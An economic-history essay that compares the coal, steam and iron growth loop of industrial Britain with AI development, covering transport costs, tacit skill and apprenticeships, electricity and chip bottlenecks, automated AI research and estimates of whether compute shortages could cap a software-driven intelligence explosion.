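The price of coal carried by road doubled after about 14 miles in 1695 and 8 miles in 1795, which fits the ten-mile rule. Bogart's *The Transport Revolution in Industrializing Britain* gives a much higher road rate of about 14 pence around 1700. Allen says such differences arise because carriers' records mostly concern goods like sugar and cloth, which needed more careful handling than coal.

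Londoners could burn northern coal only because it came by sea. By Bogart's figures, shipping coal from the Tyne cost about 5 shillings a ton around 1750, before port charges, insurance and tax. Even at Allen's road rate for 1695, carting it would have cost about 100 shillings a ton, at least four times what Londoners paid for coal.

### How much cheaper transport added

Allen worked out these rates from the price of coal in different places: 72 towns around 1695, 49 around 1795 and 144 places in 1842. After tracing the route by which coal reached each one, Allen assumed that

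**price at destination = price at origin + (miles by each kind of transport × its rate per mile)**

with an extra term for taxes and other costs at London. A statistical fit then found the rates that best matched the prices. The equation accounts for 86 to 97 per cent of the variation in price between places, so distance and type of transport explain most of the differences.

Allen finds that, after allowing for changes in wages and other costs, moving the coal of 1842 with the methods of 1695 would have cost £17 million instead of £5.9 million. Efficiency therefore improved by 0.7 per cent a year, doubling in about a century. After 1795 it improved by 1.7 per cent a year, a rate that doubles efficiency in 41 years.

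Roads contributed 42 per cent of the improvement, shipping 36 per cent, canals 16 per cent and rivers 6 per cent. The canal share is surprisingly small. Allen roughly estimates that canals carried nearly half of all the coal in 1842, but only about 15 miles on average.

Allen does not estimate how much of the growth in coal output came from better transport, but we can make a rough estimate for London using Clark and Jacks. In 1860s money, the London price fell from about 36 shillings a ton in the 1740s to 21 shillings in the 1860s, because transport became cheaper and taxes fell. If Londoners bought 1.2 per cent more coal for each 1 per cent fall in price, as Clark and Jacks assume, their purchases would have risen by a factor of (36/21)<sup>1.2</sup>, or about 1.9. The output of the north-eastern coalfield rose twelvefold, or 3.6 doublings, so cheaper transport and lower taxes together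 explain about one of those doublings.

Clark and Jacks go further, writing that output would have been "many times greater" in 1740 if carriage had already been as cheap as in 1860. Their assumption about demand doesn't support this, at least for London, though they assumed that demand rather than measuring it. London had always had access to the sea, so inland towns and coalfields had more to gain from cheaper transport. When a canal connected Birmingham to a nearby coalfield in 1769, the price of coal in the town fell from 13 shillings a ton to 7.

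The Rhondda valley in south Wales shows how much transport could limit a single coalfield's output. A railway reached the valley in 1855. Shaw-Taylor and You report that the valley's coal output then rose from 205,200 tons in 1856 to 1.25 million in 1869, doubling every five years, while national output took about 21 years to double.

Such examples can exaggerate the effect of transport, because investors built canals and railways where they already expected growth. Bogart makes this point about Lancashire, where coal output more than tripled between 1773 and 1790 after a canal opened. The local cotton industry was also booming, so output might have risen quickly anyway.

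### Rivers, canals and railways

Britain built its transport network in stages that each took decades. The railway figure for 1851 comes from *1851 England, Wales and Scotland Rail Lines* (Satchell, Wrigley and colleagues, 2023).

| Network | Period | Miles at start | Miles at end | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterways, England and Wales | 1600–1760 | 950 | 1,400 | about 290 years |
| Waterways, England and Wales | 1760–1835 | 1,400 | 4,000 | 50 years |
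| Railways, Britain | 1830–1851 | 125 | 6,336 | 3.7 years |
| Railways, Britain | 1851–1871 | 6,336 | 13,000 | 19 years |

Engineers began by making rivers navigable. Boats could reach Leeds by 1700 and came within three miles of Sheffield by 1751, but by then few useful rivers were left to improve. England's first true canal opened in 1757, to bring Lancashire coal to Liverpool. No canal crossed the Pennines, which separate the industrial towns of Lancashire and Yorkshire, until 1805.

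Canal companies had to raise money, buy land and obtain an Act of Parliament, which gave their rivals a chance to obstruct them. The north-eastern coal owners persuaded Parliament to limit the Grand Junction Canal, which linked the Midlands to London, to 50,000 tons of coal a year, while ships brought London more than two million tons.

Railways grew out of the feedback loop between coal, steam and iron. They began as tracks on which horses pulled wagons from the mines to the nearest navigable water, and the Coalbrookdale ironworks made the first known cast-iron rails in 1767. High transport costs made coal expensive in Cornwall, which gave the engineer Richard Trevithick a strong reason to build a more efficient steam engine. He used high-pressure steam, which also made the engine small enough to put on wheels. His 1804 locomotive pulled ten tons of iron, but its weight broke some of the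 cast-iron rails, and later engineers switched to stronger wrought iron.

The Stockton and Darlington Railway, the first public railway to use steam, opened in 1825 mainly to carry coal. By 1865 railways charged about 1.2 pence per ton-mile, according to Bogart, less than half what canals had charged for coal in 1842. The feedback loop between coal, steam and iron did eventually make its own transport cheaper, but more than a century after Newcomen's first engine.

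Once the technology worked, railway mileage doubled every 3.7 years between 1830 and 1851. This was faster than any of the coal, iron or steam series, though railways started from almost nothing. Much of the money came from speculation. More than a third of the mileage that Parliament authorized between 1844 and 1847 was never built, because many investors could not pay for the shares they had promised to buy.

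### Copying a model

The main thing that has to move in the software loop is a file. A trained model consists largely of its parameters, so the time needed to copy it to another data centre is

**time = number of parameters × bits per parameter / link speed**

Developers rarely publish the size of their best models, so suppose that one has a trillion parameters of 16 bits each. The file is then 16 trillion bits, or 2 terabytes. A link of 100 gigabits a second would copy it in 160 seconds, and a link of 10 gigabits a second would take 27 minutes. Even a model ten times larger would take less than four and a half hours on the slower link. Copying therefore adds almost nothing to the three months that training takes.

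An AI model can be copied to a distant data centre almost as easily as to a nearby one, and the original file stays where it was. Every data centre with suitable chips can therefore run its own copy, whereas a ton of coal could feed only one furnace.

Training one model across several distant sites is harder, because the chips have to exchange updates throughout the run. If a run has 100,000 steps and sends 2 terabytes between two sites at each step, the transfers alone would take 185 days over the faster link. Developers can use more links or exchange updates less often, but it is simpler to put the chips close together, which requires bringing a great deal of electricity to one place.

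### Chips and electricity

The hardware loop has to move chips, but shipping adds little to their price because they are so valuable. If a chip and its housing weigh 5 kilograms and sell for $30,000, air freight at $10 a kilogram adds less than 0.2 per cent. Borders can be a bigger obstacle than distance, but they do not always stop chips. Epoch AI finds that trade data are consistent with smugglers having moved more than $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia.

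Electricity is the closest modern counterpart to coal. A data centre needs a constant supply, usually over power lines that take years to plan and build. In *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, Gillett (2026) argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centres but struggles to deliver it where they need it. The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which will train models for OpenAI, should draw 1.2 gigawatts at its peak.

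Mercer (2026), in *Why some data centers wait years for electricity*, says that the grid infrastructure for a data centre can take five to 15 years, compared with one to three for the building itself. Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*, also reports years-long waits for power lines and connections.

According to Nexithon Technologies' *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (2026), data centres had asked Oncor, a Dallas utility, for 293 gigawatts by the end of September 2026. That is almost nine times its network's record load of 33.3 gigawatts. Across the United States, power stations and storage projects totalling about 2,061 gigawatts are also waiting for a connection.

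Many of these projects will never be built, like the unbuilt railways of the 1840s. Developers built only 13 per cent of the power projects that joined the national queue between 2000 and 2020. If the same share of Oncor's data centres went ahead, they would still need 38 gigawatts, more than its record demand. Texas has begun to sort the serious requests from the rest. Oncor put forward 45 gigawatts for this process, of which 10 gigawatts already had power. An audit in December 2026 is due to check the developers' claims.

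Oncor's peak load grew by about 6 per cent in the past year. At that rate it would double in 12 years, while the computing power of chips sold doubles every nine months. Electricity use doesn't have to grow as fast as computing power, because newer chips do more computing per watt, but the gap is still large.

Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, reports that developers are trying to get around the wait by turning to flexible demand and to technologies they once considered too unwieldy. Flexible demand means using less power when the grid is busiest, so existing lines can serve more customers.

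A developer can also build a data centre next to a power station or generate electricity on site, much as colliery owners burned their own coal at the pithead. Moving close to the energy source works better for computing than it did for iron, because a data centre can send its results over a network, while an ironmaster on a coalfield still had to carry the iron to customers. But on-site generators need fuel and equipment, and Martucci reports shortages of equipment and skilled workers, as well as opposition from local residents.

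These options shorten the wait but don't remove it. If a new connection takes five years, computing power that doubles every nine months will grow about a hundredfold before it is ready. Even if each watt did ten times as much computing by then, developers would need ten times as much electricity, and they would have to apply for it now. The old transport limit therefore still partly applies to the hardware loop, because new supplies of power are harder to deliver than chips.

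The software loop avoids the wait for new power almost entirely, because it runs on chips that already have power. Developers can also get more work from those chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, while the raw computing power behind it grew only 2.6×. Some of the difference may come from chips better suited to the task, but any software improvements can reach every connected data centre within hours.

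## Skilled artisans and the copying of know-how

The loop of coal, steam and iron relied on *tacit skill*, which is knowledge that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. A coal owner who sent coal to a distant ironworks by barge could not send the ability to smelt with it. Running furnaces, casting cylinders and assembling engines all took tacit skill, so each round of growth needed more people who had it.

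Furnace keepers had to hold a large furnace at a high, even heat for days, using coal whose chemistry and ash content varied greatly. Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2020), in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, describe how generations of furnace men learned to use their local coal and wrote down almost none of what they learned. The historian J. R. Harris called such skills "unanalysable pieces of expertise".

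This kind of skill spread mainly when people who had it moved or taught others nearby. In 1740 the clockmaker Benjamin Huntsman worked out how to make high-quality steel in clay crucibles, and rivals in Sheffield soon copied the method. The French could not make consistently good steel, even with strong government support.

### Millwrights, engine erectors and apprentices

Steam engines needed good metalworkers from the start. Newcomen had trouble with the pump valves until about 1712, when he got help from skilled workmen near Birmingham. Watt built an experimental engine in Scotland in 1768, but its cylinder fitted badly, and he made little progress until he moved to Boulton's Birmingham works in 1774. The ironmaster John Wilkinson then supplied cylinders bored precisely enough to hold steam behind a moving piston. Watt told his early backer John Roebuck that the main hindrance to erecting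 engines was "always smith-work".

An engine arrived at a mine in parts, and a skilled erector had to fit them together. Many engineers started out as millwrights, the craftsmen who built watermills, windmills and the shafts and gears that carried their power. *The Wheels of Change* (2024), a study of these and similar craftsmen, argues that such mechanical competence mattered much more in early industrialization than schooling or literacy.

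Such men were scarce. In 1791 Boulton begged the engineer John Rennie to lend him one man for nine days. Rennie refused, because recruiters from Denmark and America had taken some of his best workmen. Kelly and colleagues blame this shortage for Boulton and Watt's unreliable engines, long delivery times and lack of after-sales service. The firm tried to compensate by standardizing engine sizes, keeping spare parts in stock and dividing the work into narrower jobs.

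Craftsmen usually learned their trade in a seven-year apprenticeship, starting at about age 14. This put a rough limit on how fast a trade could grow through training alone. If every master trained one apprentice at a time and nobody retired, the number of masters would double every seven years. If only half of them had an apprentice, doubling would take about 12 years, and if one in five did, about 27.

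Steam horsepower doubled every 11 to 14 years, slowly enough that apprenticeship could probably have kept up in the long run. Masters could take more than one apprentice, and men could move between related trades, as some watchmakers did to cut gears for spinning machines. England's guilds were too weak to stop growing trades from taking on apprentices. The shortages of the 1770s to 1790s therefore look more like delays after a jump in demand than a permanent limit on growth. But a trade that relied on seven-year apprenticeships could not have doubled every nine months for long.

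### Did skill come before industry?

Kelly and colleagues tested whether the parts of England with the most mechanical skill industrialized first. They compared 41 counties, using the share of men who worked in textiles in 1831 as their main measure of industrialization. No census recorded occupations in the 1790s, so they used the 1851 census to find men in their sixties who worked as mechanics or toolmakers, and counted them by county of birth. Most of these men would have begun their apprenticeships in the late 1790s.

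A model explained about 70 per cent of the variation in textile share between counties, mostly through skill, farm wages in the 1760s and access to markets. A county with 10 per cent more mechanics had a textile share about 20 per cent higher, while one with 10 per cent higher wages had a share over 40 per cent lower. Literacy, banks and distance from coal added almost no explanatory power. Gloucestershire, for example, dominated the woollen industry in the mid-eighteenth century but had few mechanics, and it lost the industry to West Yorkshire.

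Mills might have attracted mechanics, rather than mechanics making the mills possible. To test for this, Kelly and colleagues looked at the fees for watchmaking apprenticeships between 1750 and 1780. Fees should have been lower where many masters competed for apprentices, so a low fee suggests that a county already had many skilled metalworkers. When they used these fees to predict skill, the estimated effect of skill on textiles rose by about half, but the margin of error more than doubled.

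The result for metalworking is more relevant to coal and iron, and there the number of mechanics explained nothing. Employment in metals in 1851 was higher near coal and in three West Midlands counties where people had worked metal since at least the sixteenth century. Kelly and colleagues think those counties had built up forging and smelting skills that would not show up in a count of mechanics. This is plausible, but ore, customers or canals could also have kept the industry there. So although the study is good evidence that skill mattered for textiles, it is weak evidence that a lack of skill held back iron.

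Steam engines may also have created skill. De Pleijt, Nuvolari and Weisdorf, in *Human Capital Formation during the First Industrial Revolution*, find that counties with more steam engines in 1800 had a larger share of skilled workers. To separate cause from effect, they use the location of coal-bearing rock, which influenced where people installed engines but could not have been a result of them. They conclude that engines raised the share of skilled workers but lowered literacy and school enrolment. VoxEU's *Human capital formation during first industrial revolution* suggests that unskilled farm workers moved into skilled jobs.

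If so, skilled workers were an output of the loop as well as an input. But this method works only if coal affected skill solely through steam engines. Kelly and colleagues find that counties near coal had more mechanics in the 1790s, and they attribute this to centuries of metalworking with cheap heat. If they are right, part of the skill that de Pleijt and colleagues credit to engines may have come from forges that predated steam.

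### The Cornish engine reports

Publishing results could spread some know-how without anyone moving or taking on an apprentice. Boulton and Watt's men left Cornwall after Watt's patent expired in 1800, and in 1811 a group of mine managers started Lean's monthly reports. These listed each engine's name, engineer, size, load, coal consumption and duty. Mine owners could see whose engines did best, and other engineers could study and copy those engines.

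Nuvolari calls this *collective invention*, meaning that rivals improve a technology by sharing what they learn. It suited Cornwall because investors often held shares in several mines, so they gained when a neighbouring mine saved coal. The reports also advertised good engineers to future employers. Richard Trevithick did not patent the high-pressure pumping engine he built in 1812, so others were free to improve it.

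After its twenty-year pause, average duty began to rise soon after the reports started. Part of the rise came from getting more out of existing engines, as at Stray Park, and monthly reports were a good way to spread such improvements. But high-pressure steam came into use at about the same time, so we can't tell how much of the rise the reports caused. An engineer who read about a better engine still had to build one, and even with the reports, average duty took 17 years to double.

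### Copying a trained model

An AI model's skill is also tacit, because nobody can write instructions that capture everything the model learned in training. But its parameters are a file, so people can copy the skill without being able to explain it and without repeating the training.

This applies only to what is in the parameters. If one copy discovers something while running an experiment, the others don't have that finding until the copy shares its notes or developers include it in later training. AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) therefore also need something like Lean's reports.

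The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an example from April 2026, in which nine agents running Anthropic's model Claude worked on an AI safety problem. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and posted their findings on a shared forum. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between a baseline result and the target, while two human researchers closed 23 per cent in a week. The agents worked 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as many as the two people, but with nine running at once, that could be less than four days. The computing cost about $22 per agent-hour.

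Chan and colleagues estimate how large an AI research workforce one developer could run. Models produce text in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, so the calculation is:

**number of researchers = tokens generated per day / tokens needed for one researcher's day of work**

Chan and colleagues estimate that the chips OpenAI has for running models could generate about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens a day. In a test of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which they treat as one researcher's working day. At that rate, the chips could do the work of 20 million researchers. They allow for a day's work to take ten times fewer or more tokens.

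| Tokens per researcher-day | Equivalent number of researchers |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 200 million |
| 500,000 | 20 million |
| 5 million | 2 million |

The estimate assumes that AI has reached the level of expert researchers and costs about as much to run as today's systems. If an expert-level model cost 100 times as much per day of work, the central figure would fall to 200,000. The calculation also counts all the chips OpenAI uses to run models, including those that serve paying customers. If only a tenth of those chips were available, the central figure would be 2 million.

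Even 200,000 would be far more than the thousands of researchers that leading AI companies employ. If masters and apprentices doubled their number every seven years, they would need about 84 years, or 12 doublings, to grow from 5,000 to 20 million. Chan and colleagues also calculate that, once AI did all the research, the AI workforce would grow 100-fold within months or years if efficiency kept improving at its current pace. The number of American researchers took seven decades to grow that much. These calculations don't show whether so many copies could work usefully at once.

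### How much AI research AI does now

No company has a workforce like that yet, because AI can't do all of a researcher's job. The most direct measure of how much it can do is the share of research work that AI does with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that this share rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026.

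That share doubled about once a month, but fewer than two more doublings would bring it to 100 per cent, and the remaining work may be harder to automate. The figure is also Anthropic's own assessment, although the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor such measures.

Looser measures give much higher numbers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that by November Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. Anthropic also estimates that AI at least collaborates in over 90 per cent of its work. OpenAI's research organization used 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* concludes that the leading companies are close to handing all execution of research work to AI. This conclusion does not extend to deciding what to work on.

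An increase in code doesn't bring an equal increase in progress. METR (2026), an independent organization that evaluates AI models, suggests that AI may write more than twice as much code as a person would for the same function. AI may also write a lot of code that nobody would have bothered to write before, worth perhaps 5 to 20 per cent as much as ordinary code. Since research also needs chips for experiments, METR guesses that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the overall pace.

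METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. This speedup is large, but much smaller than one would expect from the figures for code. The estimate is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

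### Weaknesses in judgement and debugging

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that in October 2026 the best models met about two thirds of Epoch AI's requirements. Newer models followed within weeks, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings.

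AI models can also fail at debugging. Chan and colleagues cite OpenAI's system card for GPT-6, the document describing the model's abilities and risks. GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers could complete, though the tasks took them hours or days.

*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) tested research judgement more directly. It gave AI systems research context comparable to what the human researchers behind 152 leading conference papers had, then compared the systems' decisions with those in the papers. The systems often failed to arrive at the key decisions. A different decision can be just as good, so this is weaker evidence of poor judgement than it sounds. Chan and colleagues also cite work in which AI was better than human experts, in some situations, at predicting which research ideas would succeed.

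Copying spreads weaknesses as well as skills. If a model tends to accept its first result too readily, a thousand copies checking one another may all miss the same error. Craftsmen trained by different masters were less likely to share blind spots. Chan and colleagues note that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. But the weaknesses of AI models may not last long. When a developer fixes one in a new model, every copy of that model has the fix, whereas each apprentice had to learn separately to avoid a mistake.

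### Electricians and technicians

The hardware loop still depends on skills that each worker has to learn individually. Electricians wire data centres, and technicians install and maintain the machines in chip factories. In 2023 the chipmaker TSMC delayed production at its first Arizona factory from 2024 to 2025 because it could not find enough skilled workers to install its equipment. It sent experienced technicians from Taiwan to train local workers, much as continental ironworks had once brought in British craftsmen.

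American electricians usually train for four or five years. The number of chips in leading AI supercomputers has grown 1.6× a year. If the electrical work grew as fast, it would increase about tenfold during a five-year apprenticeship. Builders can hire electricians from other kinds of construction for a while, or have factories assemble more of the equipment before it reaches the site. AI could also guide less experienced workers through a job, though following instructions is a poor substitute for having practiced the work.

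Capable robots would largely remove this limit, because one robot's skill could be copied to every other robot of the same type. The number of skilled workers could then grow as fast as factories could build robots, perhaps doubling in about a year by Davidson and Hadshar's estimate.

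## Slow trials, training runs and the need for experiments

Even a mine owner with money, good transport and skilled erectors couldn't install a better engine until someone had invented it and made it work. That took years, because inventors eventually had to test their ideas on large, expensive machines.

Watt thought of the separate condenser in 1765 and soon had a small model running, but the first commercial engines with it did not start work until 1776. Trials and the wait for Wilkinson's accurately bored cylinders took up part of those eleven years, and lack of money took up much of the rest. Watt had to earn a living surveying canals, and Roebuck, who was paying for the engine, went bankrupt in 1773.

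Smeaton made experiments easier by running them on small machines. In the 1750s he tested a model waterwheel about two feet across, changing one thing at a time, such as the flow of water or the load. He found that a wheel filled from above did about twice as much work as one pushed from below by the same water. Around 1770 he did the same for steam. He ran more than a hundred tests on a small engine near Leeds, where a failed test wouldn't flood a mine, and then built the improved engine at Long Benton.

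But a small model can behave differently from a large machine, as Smeaton warned. Watt became interested in steam while repairing a model Newcomen engine with a cylinder two inches wide. The model ran out of steam after a few strokes. Steam condenses on cold metal, and a two-inch cylinder has 25 times as much surface for its volume as a fifty-inch cylinder of the same shape. The exaggerated heat loss helped Watt notice that the engine wasted steam, but it could also have led an engineer to reject a design that would have worked well at full size.

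### Experiments on a fixed stock of chips

AI researchers also have to choose between small and large trials, and both need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 per cent of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into the final training of released models, and the rest went into experiments and other training.

The third premise of the argument for escape was that no other limit replaces the physical delays of the older loop. A shortage of chips for experiments could be such a limit. A developer may soon be able to run millions of AI researchers, but they would have to share the chips for testing their ideas, and new data centres take about two years to build.

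How much this matters depends on whether research labour and computing are *complements*, inputs that each lose value at the margin when the other is scarce, so that the scarcer one limits output. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a standard economic formula to show what follows if they are. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is:

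**pace of progress = (½K<sup>ρ</sup> + ½L<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>**

Here *K* is the computing available for experiments and *L* is the amount of research labour. Both are set to 1 today, so today's pace is also 1. The number ρ (rho) determines how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, the two inputs are complements.

Suppose that *K* stays at 1 and *L* grows without limit. When ρ is negative, L<sup>ρ</sup> shrinks towards zero, and the pace approaches (½)<sup>1/ρ</sup>. If ρ is −0.2, this limit is 0.5<sup>−5</sup>, or 32, so even unlimited researchers could raise software progress to at most 32 times today's pace.

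| Research labour | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 3.2× | 3.0× | 2.8× | 2.4× |
| 1,000 times | 32× | 18× | 10× | 4.9× |
| 1 million times | 1,000× | 109× | 24× | 5.6× |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | 1,024× | 32× | 5.7× |

*Pace of software progress compared with today, with the same computing for experiments.*

Critics of the idea of a software-driven explosion have used an estimate from American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Other economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which gives ceilings from about 2 to about 100 times today's pace.

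These ceilings limit only the pace of progress, not how far it can go. The efficiency of frontier pretraining doubles every 8 to 11 months. At 5.7 times that pace, it would double every 6 to 8 weeks, and at 32 times, every 8 to 10 days. A shortage of experiments could therefore prevent an explosion and still let AI research advance far faster than steam engineering ever did. But today's pace depends partly on computing power that grows every year, so the starting pace would probably be lower with a fixed stock of chips.

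### Evidence from four AI companies

Manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research, so Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked at how AI companies divide their spending. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1 − ρ). The inputs are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. If σ is 0, extra researchers add nothing unless they also get more experiments.

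Their method assumes that each company chooses the cheapest mix of people and computing for its research. It should then satisfy:

**ln(computing per employee) = σ × ln(wage / price of computing) + a constant**

If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing, a company that can easily replace people with computing will raise its computing per employee by more than 1 per cent. Whitfill and Wu estimated an increase of about 2.58 per cent (σ = 2.58), which makes people and computing strong substitutes. On this estimate, a shortage of chips would not stop a software explosion.

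They then assumed that researchers may need a certain number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs, rather than a certain amount of computing. As those runs grow, each experiment needs more computing. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ near zero would make researchers and experiments almost perfect complements.

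Over the decade, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computing. This could mean that experiments were getting cheaper and companies chose to replace people with them, or that experiments were getting more expensive and companies paid more because they couldn't do without them. The right explanation depends on whether experiments stay the same size or grow with the largest training runs. If computing becomes ten times cheaper while the largest runs become a hundred times larger, an experiment of fixed size becomes ten times cheaper, but one that uses a fixed fraction of the largest run becomes ten times more expensive.

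Neither estimate is solid, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing. They assumed that it was always a third of training computing, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. The estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for the same company and year implies that research computing was nine times training computing. The two figures may differ because OpenAI's accounts count many experiments as training. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but it could distort both if the true ratio changed.

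The assumption especially weakens the estimate based on frontier-size experiments. It fixes the number of such experiments each company could run, so one of the two inputs never varies. It also puts the computing used for training on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the equation fits the data so closely. The estimate based on raw computing is sensitive to how the price of computing is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated that price another way, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the value of 1 that separates substitutes from complements.

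### Can small experiments predict large models?

The dispute therefore depends on whether experiments have to grow with frontier models. Chan and colleagues call the evidence unclear. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works in ever larger models, but they can already make some predictions from very small experiments, and more research might improve those predictions.

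The Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grew by a factor of about 2.2 with each tenfold increase in training compute. Suppose a new design's advantage over the current one grows at the same rate, but at a thousandth of frontier compute it is merely as efficient as the current design. At the frontier it would be about 11 times more efficient, but a researcher who tried it only at the small scale would see no gain and might drop it. Trials of both designs at a thousandth, a ten-thousandth and a hundred-thousandth of frontier compute would reveal the trend. For each design, the three trials together would use little more than a thousandth of the compute of a frontier run. The researcher would still have to trust that the trend continued over a further thousandfold increase in compute.

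Forethought thinks that AI researchers could get around much of the shortage in several ways, any one of which would be enough. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Researchers could also design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early, or work on improvements that need few large trials, such as the software that lets a model use tools.

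A sceptic can reply that only experiments near the frontier matter, and that a fixed stock of chips allows only a fixed number of those. Forethought answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI computing power over the past ten years, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell. Algorithms kept improving anyway. This is a good argument, but it is weaker if much of the measured improvement came from using a few old inventions at larger scale, as Gundlach and colleagues argue.

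Forethought also doubts that economic estimates of ρ apply. The estimates usually come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while an explosion would multiply research labour by thousands or millions. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that raising every researcher to the level of the best would make progress six times faster. Over longer periods, companies find new ways to work with whatever they have most of, which brings ρ closer to zero. Fast AI researchers might make such changes in days or weeks.

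For these reasons Forethought puts ρ between −0.2 and 0, and concludes that a shortage of computing would probably not become a constraint until late in an explosion. It chose this range partly because it judges a ceiling below 10 times today's pace implausible, so someone who finds such a ceiling plausible has no reason to accept the range. Even within the range, the value of ρ makes a difference fairly early. With 1,000 times as much research labour, the pace is 32 times today's if ρ is 0 but only 10 times if it is −0.2.

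Forethought tentatively gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software progress within a year, without new hardware, could be equivalent to a 100,000-fold increase in training compute. At 3× a year, the higher estimate for frontier pretraining, this would take about ten and a half years. Doing it in one year would require an average pace at least ten times today's, which is impossible if ρ is below about −0.3.

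*State of play of AI progress*, a sceptical 2025 essay from Interconnects, argued that AI research depends heavily on intuitions about data and on large speculative training runs. It predicted that companies would have too few chips to let automated researchers launch such runs freely. Companies have since handed the execution of research to AI faster than the essay suggested, but that doesn't show that they would trust AI with their largest experiments.

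AI may also speed up some kinds of research much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making existing models run faster, and less where it takes many, as in designing new architectures. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that searches for better algorithms, found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1 per cent. If two steps each use half of the computing and AI cuts one of them to almost nothing, total efficiency only about doubles. Progress would then be fast at first and slow down until AI could improve the other step.

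### Steps that have to wait for other steps

More chips would not remove every delay, because some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. Suppose a project needs 20 two-day experiments. If they are independent, a team with enough chips can run them all at once and finish in two days. If each depends on the previous one's result, the project takes 40 days no matter how many researchers or chips the team has.

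The *parallelization limit* is the most research effort that can be used productively at once. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that standard growth models wrongly leave it out. In those models, each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same factor, so enough researchers could achieve any amount of progress in an instant. Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to make a robot factory more productive. No matter how many engineers there are, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, make them, test them and then build on the results.

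Coordination also limits progress. A million AI researchers are useful only if they avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. Repetition is a particular risk for copies of a single model, because they tend to have the same ideas.

Better tools can raise the limit. Trammell calls them parallelization technology and cites systems that coordinate teams of AI agents as an example. Lean's monthly reports similarly let engineers in Cornwall learn from dozens of engines running at the same time instead of waiting for their own next trial. An accurate simulator could let engineers test many changes to a factory at once.

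What happens after AI takes over research then depends on how fast these tools improve.

| How fast parallelization technology improves | Result once AI does all the research |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort grows | Progress accelerates as the standard models predict |
| More slowly than research effort, but faster than the technology being researched | Progress still accelerates, but less quickly |
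| Only fast enough to support steady exponential growth | Progress may be faster than before, but doesn't keep accelerating |

Nobody has measured which row applies to AI. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually mattered more than the parallelization limit, so we can learn little about that limit from historical growth rates. AI agents should be easier to coordinate than people, since they can share code and experiment logs without years of education. That could raise the limit a great deal at once, but the number of agents could soon grow past the new limit too.

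### How long a training run has to last

Training a new frontier model is the longest single step researchers have to wait for, and it can take three months or more. Adding chips shortens a training run only up to a point, because each update to the model depends on the one before.

The limit of about nine months on worthwhile runs comes from a trade-off. Suppose that a company wants the best possible model by a certain date. Starting earlier gives it more time to train, but commits it to older chips and algorithms. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate *g*, a run of length *t* achieves an amount of effective training proportional to *t* × e<sup>−gt</sup>. This is largest when:

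**t = 1/g**

Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3× a year and chip performance per dollar improves 1.35×. Then *g* is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4, and the best length for a training run is 8.6 months. If algorithms began to improve ten times as fast, *g* would rise to about 11.3 and the best length would fall to about a month. A company in a software explosion would therefore have a strong reason to shorten its runs.

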